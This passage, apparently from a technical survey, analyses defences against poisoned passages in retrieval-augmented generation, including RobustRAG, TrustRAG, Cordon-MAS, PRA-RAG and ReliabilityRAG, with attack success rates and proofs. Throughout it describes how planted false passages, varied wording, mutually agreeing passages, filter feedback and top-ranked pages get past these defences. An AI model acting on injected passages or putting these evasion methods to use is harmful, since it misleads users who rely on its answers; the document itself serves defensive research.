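An attacker can also write passages that state the same falsehood in different ways. Zhou and colleagues tested this with passages that varied in meaning, reasoning and style. On HotpotQA, with five passages planted per question, the first stage of TrustRAG reduced the planted share of retrieved passages from 99% to 1% when the planted passages were ordinary, but only from 88% to 50% when they were varied. On NQ, the share fell from 48% to 10% for ordinary passages and from 29% to 22% for varied ones.

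With both stages running, the attack success rates for Mistral Nemo 12B look better, at 1% to 9% on NQ and 7% to 18% on HotpotQA. The second stage alone gave 3% to 12% on NQ and 8% to 22% on HotpotQA, so clustering added little. Zhou and colleagues concede that varied passages can get past the first stage, but argue that an attacker still faces a trade-off, because only passages that closely resemble each other can mislead the model. The evidence for this is thin, since they don't report how often the varied passages succeeded without a defence. Variation did make passages harder to retrieve on NQ, but much less so on HotpotQA.

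RAGDefender held up better in Kim and colleagues' tests. On MS MARCO, with two planted passages for every honest one, attacks succeeded 15% of the time when the planted passages were chosen to be as unlike each other as possible, compared with 97% without a defence. Changing words or sentence structure gave rates of 8% to 13%. Rewording may have helped the attacker less because RAGDefender doesn't require suspect passages to share long sequences of words, as TrustRAG's first stage does. Kim and colleagues also planted groups of passages that supported different wrong answers to the same question. With ten planted passages for every honest one, these attacks succeeded 18% of the time on NQ, compared with 99% without a defence. They acknowledge having no proof that planted passages must cluster, and they leave stronger evasion to later work.

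Jiao and colleagues ran two such tests on GuardRAG. In the first, they divided five planted passages into groups of three and two with different content, and the attack succeeded only 6% of the time. But GuardRAG can delete only one cluster, and it removed 99% of the planted passages, so the two groups must nearly always have ended up in the same cluster. The test therefore provides little evidence about passages that are really separate. In the second test, the attacker used feedback from the filter to choose five passages from 15 candidates. GuardRAG then removed 72% of the planted passages, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without a defence. Someone who plants pages on the open web would rarely have such direct feedback, though they could still try different versions and see which ones changed the system's answers.

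## How does answering from each passage separately contain a false one?

When the model reads all k passages in one prompt, a false passage can change how it reads the others. An attacker might write in one passage that every source naming Everest is out of date, and the model could then discount the other passages. With isolation, the model answers from each passage separately, so the false claim can affect only the answer from its own passage. If k′ of the k passages are false, at most k′ of the k answers can be corrupt, whatever the attacker writes.

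### Looking for the same answer elsewhere

In *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022) described an early defence that searches more widely for independent support. They reasoned that large collections repeat most facts about well-known subjects. For example, a vandal who changes Barack Obama's birthplace on his Wikipedia page may well leave it unchanged on his mother's page.

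Their method has GPT-3 generate roughly ten new questions that use different words but have the same answer as the original. For "What is the largest city in Turkey?", one of these was "What city in Turkey has the most people?" The system searches with each new question, then answers the original question from each resulting set of 100 passages.

To decide which answers to trust, the system counts the passages in a set that contain the answer's exact words, and it treats the answer as confident if there are more than five. It keeps its first answer if that one is confident. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among the confident answers from the new searches. On NQ, with one article altered per question, confident answers were right about 65 percentage points more often than the rest.

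Weller and colleagues simulated an attack by replacing the correct answer with another name, date or number of the same type throughout 1 to 100 Wikipedia articles per question. They tested only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. When 100 articles were altered, accuracy on TriviaQA was 33.2% with the defence and 13.8% without it. On NQ, the defence raised accuracy by up to 14 points. A plain majority vote, proposed in an earlier paper, did worse on both datasets.

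Some of the accuracy that remained under the heaviest attack was not due to the defence. Weller and colleagues examined 20 correct answers by hand and found that 13 came from the model's memory, while the other seven were alternative forms of the answer that the simulated attack had failed to replace. They also expect the method to work less well for subjects that few articles mention.

An attacker could also plant six passages that agree, which would be enough for a false answer to be treated as confident. The votes aren't really separate either, because the model still reads 100 passages at a time and the same altered page can turn up in several searches. Nothing limits how many votes one page can affect.

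### Counting keywords

RobustRAG, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, does set such a limit, because each passage produces one answer. Combining the answers is harder than it sounds. A simple vote would treat "Mount Everest" and "The highest mountain is named Everest" as different answers, so Xiang and colleagues count keywords instead:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies "I don't know" if the passage contains nothing relevant.
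2. RobustRAG drops the "I don't know" replies. The number of answers left is n.
3. It extracts the informative words from each answer, such as names, nouns and numbers, along with phrases made of several such words in a row. Each keyword counts once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it.
4. It removes every keyword that appears in fewer than μ answers.
5. It sorts the remaining keywords alphabetically and gives them to the same model with the question, but without the passages. The model then writes the final answer.

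The threshold is

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where α is a share of the answers and β is a fixed maximum. In the 2024 version, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.3 and β to 3 for short answers.

Suppose all ten passages yield an answer to the mountain question, nine of them "Mount Everest" and one "Mount Fuji". Both 0.3 × 10 and β are 3, so the threshold is 3. "Everest" meets it with nine answers, but "Fuji" appears in only one and is dropped. The model writes its final answer from "Everest", "Mount" and "Mount Everest", with no sign that any passage mentioned Fuji.

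Suppose that most of the passages are about mountains in general. Seven yield "I don't know", two yield "Mount Everest" and one yields "Mount Fuji". With n = 3, the threshold is 0.9, so any keyword that appears even once passes, and "Fuji" survives alongside "Everest". The final prompt lists the keywords without their counts, so the model can't tell that "Everest" appeared twice and "Fuji" only once, and it has to choose between them from memory.

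The threshold falls as n falls because a fixed threshold of 3 would discard every keyword when only two uncorrupted passages could answer the question. But a lower threshold also keeps false answers with little support. At α = 0.3, the rule keeps a single false answer whenever n is 3 or less, and two false answers that agree whenever n is 6 or less.

Counting words can still miss agreement between answers that use different names. Everest is also called Sagarmatha, and a correct answer that used this name would add nothing to the count for "Everest".

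### Choosing one word at a time

Xiang and colleagues also propose decoding aggregation, which combines the passages as the model writes. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. RobustRAG first leaves out any passage to which the model would almost certainly reply "I don't know". The model then calculates the probabilities separately for each remaining passage, and RobustRAG averages them across passages.

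Suppose the answer so far is "Mount" and three passages remain. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next word | First Everest passage | Second Everest passage | Fuji passage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Fuji | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

"Everest" leads by 0.23. RobustRAG compares this lead with a threshold, η. If the lead is larger, RobustRAG adds the leading word to the answer. If not, it adds the word that the model would choose without any passages, which an attacker can't influence through the search. It then repeats the process with every passage to choose the next word.

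For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set η to 0, so the model falls back on its memory only when there is a tie. The two-to-one majority that keyword aggregation failed to use is therefore enough here. An answer can also win without a majority, because the method considers the model's confidence. Without the first Everest passage, "Fuji" would average 0.47 and "Everest" about 0.38, so a false passage that states its answer plainly can outscore an accurate one that only implies it.

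For longer texts, decoding aggregation uses an η of 0.1 or 0.4, because many words in a paragraph follow from grammar or from the sentence so far, and the model can supply them without the passages. In one test, Mistral 7B wrote short biographies from ten passages, one of which gave a false date of birth. The false date appeared in 86% of the undefended biographies and in none written with either form of RobustRAG. When another model rated the biographies out of 100, the average under attack was 71 with decoding aggregation (at η = 0.1), 62 with keyword aggregation and 56 with no defence. Keyword aggregation probably scored lower than decoding aggregation because a list of keywords loses much of what a paragraph needs.

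Decoding aggregation requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. Xiang and colleagues didn't run it on GPT-3.5 because they would have needed a separate request for every token. Keyword aggregation needs only the text of the answers.

### Isolating groups

The later version of RobustRAG can isolate small groups of passages instead of single ones. The model can then combine facts from passages in the same group, which may give a better answer. But one false passage can corrupt its whole group's answer. With ten passages in groups of two, a single false passage affects one answer in five instead of one in ten. If all ten passages are in one group, the system is undefended RAG. Xiang and colleagues kept a group size of one in their main tests.

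They also require the honest passages that help answer the question to outnumber the false ones. This replaces the weaker condition that fewer than half of the passages are false.

### The first results

In the 2024 tests, Xiang and colleagues took 100 questions from each dataset, retrieved ten passages per question with Google Search, and put one false passage among the ten. To make the attack stronger, they repeated the false content ten times within that passage. These are the results for Mistral 7B, a small model of the time, on RealtimeQA, with those from the later version for comparison:

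| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 16% |
| Keywords, 2024 version (α = 0.3) | 7% | 57% |
| Decoding, 2024 version | 9% | 55% |
| Keywords, later version (α = 0.2) | 15% | 72% |
| Decoding, later version | 11% | 56% |

With 100 questions, each percentage point is one question, so the small differences mean little. The change in keyword aggregation is larger, and the threshold probably explains much of it. At α = 0.2, a keyword that appears in only one answer is kept when n is 5 or less, instead of 3 or less, so more keywords reach the final prompt, both correct and false. Xiang and colleagues also changed how they extract keywords, which may have contributed.

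The lower threshold gives less protection against two false passages that agree. With ten passages and α = 0.2, the threshold never exceeds 2, so their shared answer always reaches the final prompt. The model may still answer correctly, but it has to rely on what it learned in training to do so.

With GPT-3.5 on RealtimeQA, keyword aggregation cut the attack's success rate from 31.6% to 4.6%, but accuracy under attack was 51.6% with or without it. The defence prevented most of the attack's false answers without increasing the total number of correct ones.

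### Why a later test found higher rates

Zhou and colleagues retested keyword aggregation to compare it with TrustRAG, using one planted passage per question. Each cell shows the attack success rate without a defence, then with RobustRAG.

| Model | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 51% → 9% | 68% → 27% | 43% → 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% → 27% | 81% → 50% | 70% → 19% |
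| GPT-4o | 39% → 28% | 48% → 27% | 24% → 22% |

RobustRAG reduced attack success in every case, but rarely to the level that Xiang and colleagues had reported. With GPT-4o, it also lowered accuracy under attack, from 56% without the defence to 39% with it on NQ, and from 67% to 50% on MS MARCO.

The difference is most likely due to the number of useful honest passages. In this test one in five retrieved passages was planted, compared with one in ten in the original test. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of retrieved passages don't directly contain the right answer. If so, four honest passages would supply only 1.2 correct answers on average. Adding the false answer gives an n of about 2, well below the point at which keyword aggregation starts to remove single votes. Nine honest passages would supply about 2.7 correct answers, which brings n close to that point. Google's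 results may also contain the answer more often than passages from a fixed collection.

This arithmetic is somewhat uncertain. When Zhou and colleagues measured running time, they listed eleven model calls per question for RobustRAG, which would fit one call for each of ten passages and one for the final answer. If RobustRAG also read ten passages in the main test, the share of false passages explains less of the difference.

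On HotpotQA, the model may answer "I don't know" from a genuine passage that contains only one of the facts needed, while the planted passage states a complete answer. This fits the 50% attack success rate for Llama, the highest in the table.

Attack success also depends on the model, though the strongest of the three did not do best. On NQ, attacks against RobustRAG succeeded 9% of the time with Mistral Nemo and 28% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have replied "I don't know" more often when an honest passage was vague, which would leave fewer answers to count and so lower the threshold. With RobustRAG and no attack, its accuracy on NQ was 45%, compared with 57% for Mistral Nemo. These results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

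The defence weakens quickly as the number of planted passages grows. For Llama on NQ, attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 27% of the time with one planted passage, 46% with two and 63% with three. Even two planted passages out of five may equal or outnumber the honest passages that contain the answer.

In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) tested their own filter on sets built by adding false passages to honest ones, as Xiang and colleagues did. Their analysis explicitly assumes that false passages are a minority, that the honest passages agree, and that at least two honest passages support the correct answer. Even under these assumptions, keyword aggregation at α = 0.3 would not always exclude a false answer, because it lets one through when only two honest answers oppose it.

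### Keeping retrieved text away from the final writer

RobustRAG limits how many answers a false passage can affect, but the model still reads each passage in full, and a persuasive one can determine its own answer completely. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, divide the work differently. In their system, nothing that writes the final answer may read retrieved text. Four agents, each a language model with its own task and its own limited view of the evidence, handle a question in turn:

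- The Extractor reads the passages and reduces them to short claims, each with an entity, a relation, an object and a source. The Fuji passage might become "highest mountain / is / Mount Fuji".
- The Auditor sees only the claims and rejects those that look risky.
- The Gate decides whether the approved claims are sufficient and consistent enough to answer the question.
- The Synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims alone.

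The Auditor's risk score for a claim c is

$$R(c) = I(c)\,(1 - S(c))$$

S is the share of other sources' claims about the same entity that agree with c. I measures how much the answer would change if c were removed. The Auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65 and approves those at 0.45 or below. Claims in between count as uncertain and don't reach the Synthesizer.

Suppose two sources name Everest, one names Fuji, and the Fuji claim has an influence of 0.8. No other source agrees with it, so S is 0, the score is 0.8, and the Auditor rejects it. If the attacker plants two more passages that name Fuji, two of the four other claims agree, so S rises to 0.5 and the score falls to 0.4. The Auditor now approves all three Fuji claims. A correct claim with the same influence that only one source makes would score 0.8, and the Auditor would reject it.

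Wording also matters under Yu and colleagues' rule, which counts two objects as agreeing only if they share more than half of their combined words. "Everest" and "Mount Everest" share one of two, exactly half, so they would count as disagreeing. RobustRAG's use of keywords avoids this kind of mismatch.

Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS on 50 questions from each of five datasets, with ten retrieved passages and the DeepSeek-Chat model. The false passages came from Confundo, an attack designed to work even after a system reranks or paraphrases the text. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The average attack success rate was 27.5% with no defence, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 2.1% with Cordon-MAS.

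The comparison with RobustRAG may not be fair. In Yu and colleagues' sample outputs, RobustRAG's answers mention "both groups" and compare them in prose. This suggests that their version split the ten passages into two groups and used a model to compare the results. If so, one false passage could corrupt one of the two groups' answers. The number of false passages is also unclear. Yu and colleagues describe the standard attack as one planted document per question, but they count 238 retrieved planted documents for 50 questions from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, which is nearly five per question.

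Cordon-MAS also avoids many false answers by not answering. With no attack, it answered only 60% of questions. When it did answer, it was right more often than undefended RAG, but it gave slightly fewer correct answers overall, about 49% compared with 53%.

Yu and colleagues attribute the protection to keeping retrieved text away from the Synthesizer. They argue that a model can't inspect a false passage without being influenced by it, so telling it to watch for contradictions is not enough. When they gave a single model such instructions on SciFact and NQ, attack success fell only from 34% to 24%, and the model's output sometimes endorsed a false claim even after its reasoning had identified the contradiction.

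Their results suggest that separation protects less than they believe. When they removed the Auditor but still kept the Synthesizer from reading the passages, average attack success was 41%, higher than the 27.5% they report for undefended RAG. These figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different sets of runs, and attack success against the complete system was 6% in one set and 2.1% in the other. Still, most of the protection seems to come from comparing sources and from refusing to answer when there is too little evidence. Shortening a false claim to a few words doesn't correct it, and the Synthesizer is instructed to trust what it receives.

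Attack success was also higher than the low average in a larger test. On about 100 new SciFact questions, the attack succeeded 65.3% of the time with no defence and 46.9% with the basic Auditor, compared with 2% for Cordon-MAS in the main test. Yu and colleagues say the new questions drew more false passages that agreed with one another, and they consider the larger sample more reliable. An improved Auditor, which also checks claims against the model's own knowledge, reduced the rate to 26.5%. On NQ, the attack succeeded only 8.1% of the time without a defence, and Cordon-MAS reduced this to 4.0%.

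The system is weakest when false passages agree with one another, as the risk formula would predict. When Yu and colleagues planted passages designed to support one another, about 70% of the false claims got past the Auditor. In another test they planted five passages per question, each presenting the falsehood as a correction of earlier research. On SciFact, this attack succeeded 62% of the time with no defence, 60% with the basic Auditor and 26% with the improved one.

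## What can be proved about answers combined in this way?

An attack success rate covers only the attacks that researchers tried, and it can change greatly with the false passages used, as the results for Cordon-MAS show. Once a defence is public, attackers can study it and design new attacks. Xiang and colleagues wanted to avoid a cycle of new defences and new attacks, so they looked for answers that they could prove safe against anything an attacker might write.

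They call a system τ-certifiably robust on a question if

$$M(r, a) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}$$

where a is the reference answer, M scores an answer against it, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all answers the system could give when an attacker puts any text in k′ of the k passages. The number τ is therefore a lower bound on quality. For short answers, M is 1 if the answer contains the reference and 0 otherwise, so certified accuracy counts the questions where τ is 1.

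An attacker can choose from infinitely many passages, so no test could cover them all. Isolation makes the problem manageable because an attacker who inserts k′ false passages controls only k′ answers. The false passages push out the lowest-ranked honest ones, but the answers from the remaining honest passages stay the same, and the aggregation rule limits how much the k′ corrupt answers can affect the final answer.

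### Votes

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG counts votes. Suppose one of ten passages is false. Of the other nine, six yield "Everest", two yield "K2" and one yields "I don't know". The attacker's best move is to add a vote for K2, which makes the result six to three. Everest wins whatever the false passage contains, because its lead of four before the attacker's vote is greater than k′, which is 1.

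If the nine honest answers split five to four, one false passage naming K2 produces a tie, and the result depends on how the system breaks ties. The proof then fails, and Xiang and colleagues give the question a τ of zero.

This argument only holds if the vote produces a single decision. RAGPart also uses a vote, but to select several passages, and Pathmanathan and colleagues explain that the usual guarantee doesn't carry over. The model must also give the same answer every time it reads the same passage. Xiang and colleagues ensured this for Mistral and Llama by always taking the most likely token. GPT-3.5 had no deterministic setting, so they averaged five runs, which makes its certified figures less strict.

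### Keywords

When the answers are free text, RobustRAG gives the model a list of keywords, and the attacker may be able to change the list. Take the same nine passages, treat each name as one keyword, and use the 2024 settings (α = 0.3 and β = 3). Eight honest passages give an answer and the false one makes nine, so the threshold μ is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. What the attacker can do with a keyword depends on c, the number of honest answers that contain it:

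- If c is at least μ, the keyword always stays on the list, because the attacker can add to a count but can't reduce it. "Everest" has six.
- If c is less than μ − k′, here 1.7, the keyword never gets onto the list. "Fuji" has none, and the false passage can add only one.
- If c is between these values, the attacker decides. "K2" has two, and a false passage naming it would bring the count to three.

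The list can therefore contain "Everest" alone or "Everest" and "K2". The certification procedure runs the model on both lists and takes the lower score. It also covers the case where the false passage yields "I don't know". This lowers the threshold to 2.4, and here leaves only "Everest" on the list. If the attacker controls m keywords, there are 2^m lists to check. Above 15 keywords, or 32,768 lists, Xiang and colleagues don't check the lists and count the question as uncertified.

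The proof also requires μ to be greater than k′. Otherwise the attacker can add a word that no honest passage contains, and there are too many such words to check. The published pseudocode sorts only words from honest answers, so it needs this condition as an extra check. With one false passage and α = 0.3, at least three honest passages must give an answer before μ exceeds 1. Because μ never exceeds 3 at these settings, three false passages that agree can always add a word of their choice, so a keyword certificate can cover at most two false passages.

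### Decoding

For decoding aggregation, the later version of RobustRAG sums the next-word probabilities instead of averaging them, so its values of η are about ten times larger. Each passage can add at most 1 to a word's total, so k′ false passages can reduce the leading word's advantage by at most k′.

With η = 0, the setting for short answers, the proof works like the one for votes. Suppose "Everest" has a total of 5.6 across the honest passages and "K2" has 1.9. One false passage can cut the lead from 3.7 to 2.7, so "Everest" still wins. The proof has to succeed for every word of the answer.

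For biographies, the more cautious setting is η = 4. With one false passage, the lead among the honest passages determines which words are possible:

| Lead | Possible next word |
|---|---|
| More than 5 | The leading word |
| More than 3, up to 5 | The leading word, or the word the model would choose without any passages |
| 3 or less | The word the model would choose without any passages |

The attacker can't introduce a new word in any of these cases. If η were smaller than k′, the attacker could introduce one when the lead is small, and the proof would fail.

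Each medium lead creates two possible continuations, so ten of them could produce 1,024 different biographies. At η = 4, Xiang and colleagues certified average scores of 51.2 out of 100 for Mistral 7B and 41.6 for Llama 2 7B, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. When η = 1 produced too many biographies to score, they scored a random sample of 100. The sample can miss the worst biography, so its lowest score may be too high, and the averages for that setting (45.6 and 38.8) are estimates.

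### How many questions have a proof

In the 2024 tests, with one false passage in ten and 100 questions per dataset, Xiang and colleagues certified 69% to 71% of answers on a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA. For short written answers, they give ranges of 24% to 49% on RealtimeQA and 27% to 47% on NQ, although their table also includes a 51% on NQ. Here are the certified figures beside the accuracy they measured when they planted a false passage:

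| Model and aggregation | RealtimeQA, certified | RealtimeQA, under attack | NQ, certified | NQ, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, keywords | 45% | 57% | 47% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, decoding | 41% | 55% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B, keywords | 49% | 55% | 51% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B, decoding | 24% | 49% | 27% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | 38% | 52% | 37% | 53% |

Undefended RAG has a certified accuracy of zero, because a single false passage can influence the whole prompt. For RobustRAG, accuracy under attack is higher than certified accuracy in every row, as expected if the certified figure is a lower bound. The difference reaches 28 points for Mistral with decoding on NQ. We can't tell from these results whether a better attack would succeed on some of those questions or the certified figure is lower than it needs to be.

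The samples are small. If 71 of 100 questions have a certificate, the share among all similar questions could plausibly be from about 61% to 79%.

The later version certifies fewer answers with keywords. For Mistral on RealtimeQA, the certified figure fell from 45% to 38%, while clean accuracy rose from 59% to 71%. On NQ, the certified figure fell from 47% to 26%, while clean accuracy rose from 54% to 61%. The lower α, which lets more false keywords through, probably explains much of the drop.

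Certified accuracy also falls as the number of false passages rises. On multiple-choice questions it was still above 50% with three false passages in ten, but it reached zero with five. Even if the other five passages all vote for the right answer, the lead is only five, and the proof needs a lead greater than five. With k′ false passages among k, the lead can't exceed k − k′, so k′ has to be less than half of k. A better model wouldn't change this as long as every passage has an equal vote.

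An attacker who can edit honest passages is harder to defend against, because one edit can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up. When Xiang and colleagues allowed one edited passage instead of one added passage, Mistral's certified accuracy fell from 71% to 59% on multiple choice. With decoding, it fell from 37% to 23% on RealtimeQA and from 29% to 13% on NQ.

### What a certificate doesn't cover

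A certificate applies to one question, one set of honest passages and one value of k′. If six honest passages repeat the same mistake, their vote is just as stable as a correct one, and the system will reliably give the wrong answer. If the operator assumes one false passage and there are two, the proof no longer applies. An operator who searches the open web can't be sure how many of the retrieved passages are false.

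Certification can't run on live questions because it needs a reference answer for scoring and a set of passages known to be honest, and a deployed system has neither. The system could still report how many votes the winning answer leads by. If the lead is more than two votes, changing any one passage can't change the result, since that would move at most one vote from the winner to a rival. A user would then know that the answer didn't depend on a single passage, though all the passages might be wrong.

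Certified results also use the lenient string-matching score, so a certified answer may name both Everest and K2.

### Limiting the shift in the embedding

Other researchers have looked for different guarantees. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, prove one for a defence that looks for contradictions between answers. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, prove a limit on how far false passages can move an embedding. Their method doesn't ask the model to answer from each passage:

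1. The system retrieves more passages than it needs, eight in the main tests, and forms every possible combination of three. There are 56.
2. It joins the three embeddings in each combination into one longer list of numbers, then measures the angle between every pair of lists.
3. For each combination, it finds the smallest angle that takes in more than half of all the combinations. It selects the combination for which this angle is smallest.
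4. It averages the three selected embeddings, giving more weight to passages that match the question, and passes the result to the model in place of text. For commercial models, Llama 3 8B first converts the average into text.

The method relies on most combinations containing no false passages. If one of eight passages is false, 35 of the 56 possible combinations of three meet this requirement. If two are false, only 20 do, which is less than half, so the condition fails. A vote among the eight passages could tolerate up to three false ones if the others agreed.

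Let F(X) be the combination selected from the original passages X, and F(X′) the one selected after an attack. Let R be an angle large enough that, after any permitted attack, more than half of the combinations are within R of F(X). The theorem is

$$d(F(X), F(X')) \le 2R$$

where d is the angle between the two. More than half of the combinations lie within R of F(X), and more than half lie within R of F(X′), so at least one combination must be in both groups. Since it is within R of each centre, the centres can't be more than 2R apart. Tan and colleagues use an approximation to find the centre, which raises the limit to three times an estimated R.

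Unlike RobustRAG's certificate, this limit doesn't prove that the answer is correct. In the mountain example's invented embeddings, the Everest and Fuji passages are only 13° apart. The average limits that Tan and colleagues report are much larger. Under the PoisonedRAG attack on NQ, they are about 70° for Mistral 7B and 100° for Vicuna 7B. Two embeddings at 90° have a cosine similarity of zero, so a limit of 100° lets the attack replace the selected combination with an unrelated one.

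Tan and colleagues need a stronger assumption to show that the selected combination contains no false passage. In their appendix, they assume that most honest combinations lie close together and that every combination with a false passage lies some distance outside that group, even though they say earlier that they don't assume strict separation between honest and false passages. They acknowledge that no method of this type can guarantee an honest selection without this gap. A false passage that copies an honest one and changes only the name of the mountain might leave no such gap.

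*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar condition. Its filter measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate model that reads it with the question, and keeps passages whose effects resemble those of the majority. The paper proves that the filter keeps only honest passages if most passages are honest, the honest ones have similar effects, and every false one has a sufficiently different effect. It adds that not every false passage will meet the last condition.

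Tan and colleagues compared PRA-RAG with RobustRAG's keyword aggregation under the PoisonedRAG attack. They describe 20% of the passages as poisoned, but they round down, so the actual share is one in eight. Each cell shows accuracy under attack, then attack success.

| Model and dataset | Undefended | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, NQ | 26%, 46% | 66%, 9% | 62%, 1% |
| Mistral 7B, MS MARCO | 33%, 18% | 66%, 12% | 63%, 1% |
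| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 17%, 48% | 56%, 24% | 37%, 3% |
| Vicuna 7B, NQ | 31%, 45% | 40%, 8% | 49%, 1% |
| Vicuna 7B, MS MARCO | 35%, 33% | 40%, 7% | 68%, 1% |
| Vicuna 7B, HotpotQA | 23%, 43% | 31%, 10% | 49%, 0% |

PRA-RAG stopped more attacks in every case. It also gave more correct answers with Vicuna, but fewer with Mistral, and on HotpotQA the difference was 19 points.

The theorem probably doesn't account for much of this protection. In another test, four of 20 passages were false, so fewer than half of the combinations were free of false text and the guarantee didn't apply. Attacks still succeeded at most 3% of the time. When Tan and colleagues gave Mistral the text of the three selected passages instead of their averaged embedding, attack success on NQ rose from 1% to 9%. If the selected passages had never been false, this change should have made little difference. Some false passages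 were probably selected, and averaging then weakened their effect.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of passages, so Tan and colleagues check a random sample of about 200. They prove that, with high probability, the angle they find in the sample is no larger than the true one. If it is smaller, they underestimate how far an attack could move the embedding. They found little difference between the two angles in practice, but concede that they can't rule out a larger difference without further assumptions.

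## Can contradictions between separate answers show which passages to keep?

RobustRAG keeps passages apart until the end, which loses detail, especially in long answers. ReliabilityRAG, which Shen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, is meant to avoid this loss. The model still answers from each passage alone, but ReliabilityRAG uses those answers only to decide which passages to keep. The model then reads the kept passages together and writes its answer.

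### From answers to a graph

The method relies on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how two statements relate. An NLI model reads two statements and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. ReliabilityRAG uses one as follows:

1. The language model answers the question from each passage alone. ReliabilityRAG drops any passage that yields "I don't know".
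2. The NLI model compares every pair of remaining answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs.
3. ReliabilityRAG builds a graph with a point for each passage. It draws a line between two passages if the NLI model gives a probability of at least 0.5 that their answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest group of passages with no lines between them. Mathematicians call any group without lines an independent set, and the largest one a maximum independent set.
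5. If several groups tie for largest, it picks the one with the higher-ranked passages.
6. The language model answers the question from the chosen passages together.

Shen and colleagues illustrate this with five passages, two of them false. Numbered by search rank, the groups {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} tie for largest. These invented answers to the mountain question would produce the same tie:

| Rank | Answer from this passage alone | Contradicts |
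|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mountain in Asia | 4 |
| 2 | A mountain in Asia | 4 |
| 3 | Mount Everest | 4 and 5 |
| 4 | Mont Blanc (false) | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| 5 | Mount Fuji (false) | 3 and 4 |

Everest and Fuji are both in Asia, so either passage can be grouped with passages 1 and 2, but they can't be in the same group. The two possible groups differ only in their third passage, so ReliabilityRAG chooses the group with the Everest passage, which is ranked third, over the one with the Fuji passage, which is ranked fifth. If the two passages had swapped ranks, it would have kept the Fuji passage.

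### Search rank as evidence

Shen and colleagues treat rank as evidence because search engine companies have fought for more than two decades against people who try to push their pages up the results, so an attacker should find it harder to reach first place than tenth. Rank only breaks ties between groups of equal size, so a larger group of low-ranked passages beats a smaller group of high-ranked ones. In a tie, the first-ranked passage outweighs all the others combined, so {1, 9, 10} beats {2, 3, 4}.

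This rule helps an attacker whose page ranks first. Ranking first may be easy in a data void, because the only page about an invented contest has no other pages to outrank.

A passage's rank can also reflect relevance rather than trustworthiness. Many systems reorder search results with a second model that scores how well each passage fits the question, and a false passage can fit perfectly. Shen and colleagues reordered results this way in their own tests because Google's snippets were often cut off. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one planted passage to rank first after reordering. The attack got past TrustRAG and AstuteRAG, another defence that compares sources.

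### What the theorem requires

Suppose that the NLI model makes no mistakes, the honest answers all agree, every false answer contradicts them, and fewer than half of the k passages are false. If k′ passages are false, the honest passages form a group of k − k′. A group with a false passage can't include any honest ones, so it has at most k′ members. The largest group therefore consists of exactly the honest passages.

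The main theorem allows for mistakes. Let ε₁ be the chance that the NLI model wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a false one. Let m be the number of honest passages, k − k′. The theorem requires that at most a fifth of the passages are false and that

$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

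Here e is about 2.718, μ is a number between 0 and ½ that divides the tolerance between the two kinds of mistake, and δ is a small safety margin. If these conditions hold and k is large enough, the chance that the chosen group includes a false passage shrinks exponentially as k grows.

If two of ten passages are false, m is 8. Setting μ close to ½ and δ close to 0 then allows ε₁ to be up to about 6% and ε₂ up to about 14%. Setting μ to ¼ raises the limit on ε₂ to 23% but lowers the limit on ε₁ to 3%.

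The NLI model that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, and 70% accurate on ANLI, whose pairs are deliberately difficult. Error rates of 9% and 30% would break the theorem's conditions. But those rates include mistakes that don't matter here, such as confusing "implies" with "neither", and the benchmarks' sentences differ from short answers to a single question. Shen and colleagues don't report how often the model misjudged the answers in their tests, so we can't tell whether the conditions held.

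Even if they did, the theorem would guarantee little for ten passages. The proof adds two failure probabilities, and at μ = ½ its upper limit for the first alone is 56%. The true chance of failure is probably much lower, but the proof doesn't establish that. Adding passages doesn't necessarily help either. The limit on ε₁ falls as m rises, so an NLI model with a fixed error rate eventually exceeds it. With 80 honest passages, the limit is about 0.6%.

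The proof also assumes that the NLI model's mistakes are independent. But honest answers to a factual question often use the same words, so if the model misses the contradiction between "Mount Fuji" and one "Mount Everest" answer, it will probably miss it for the others too.

Finally, k includes only passages relevant to the question. When Shen and colleagues checked their search results, the correct answer appeared word for word in only 31% of passages for NQ, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA. At the NQ rate, nine passages free of misinformation would supply about 2.8 correct answers. One false passage would then account for 26% of the answers, above the theorem's limit of 20%.

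To study small numbers of passages, Shen and colleagues simulated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%. They conclude that the method tolerates about three false passages among ten relevant ones, or seven among 20. These simulations also treat the mistakes as independent.

### Results against false statements

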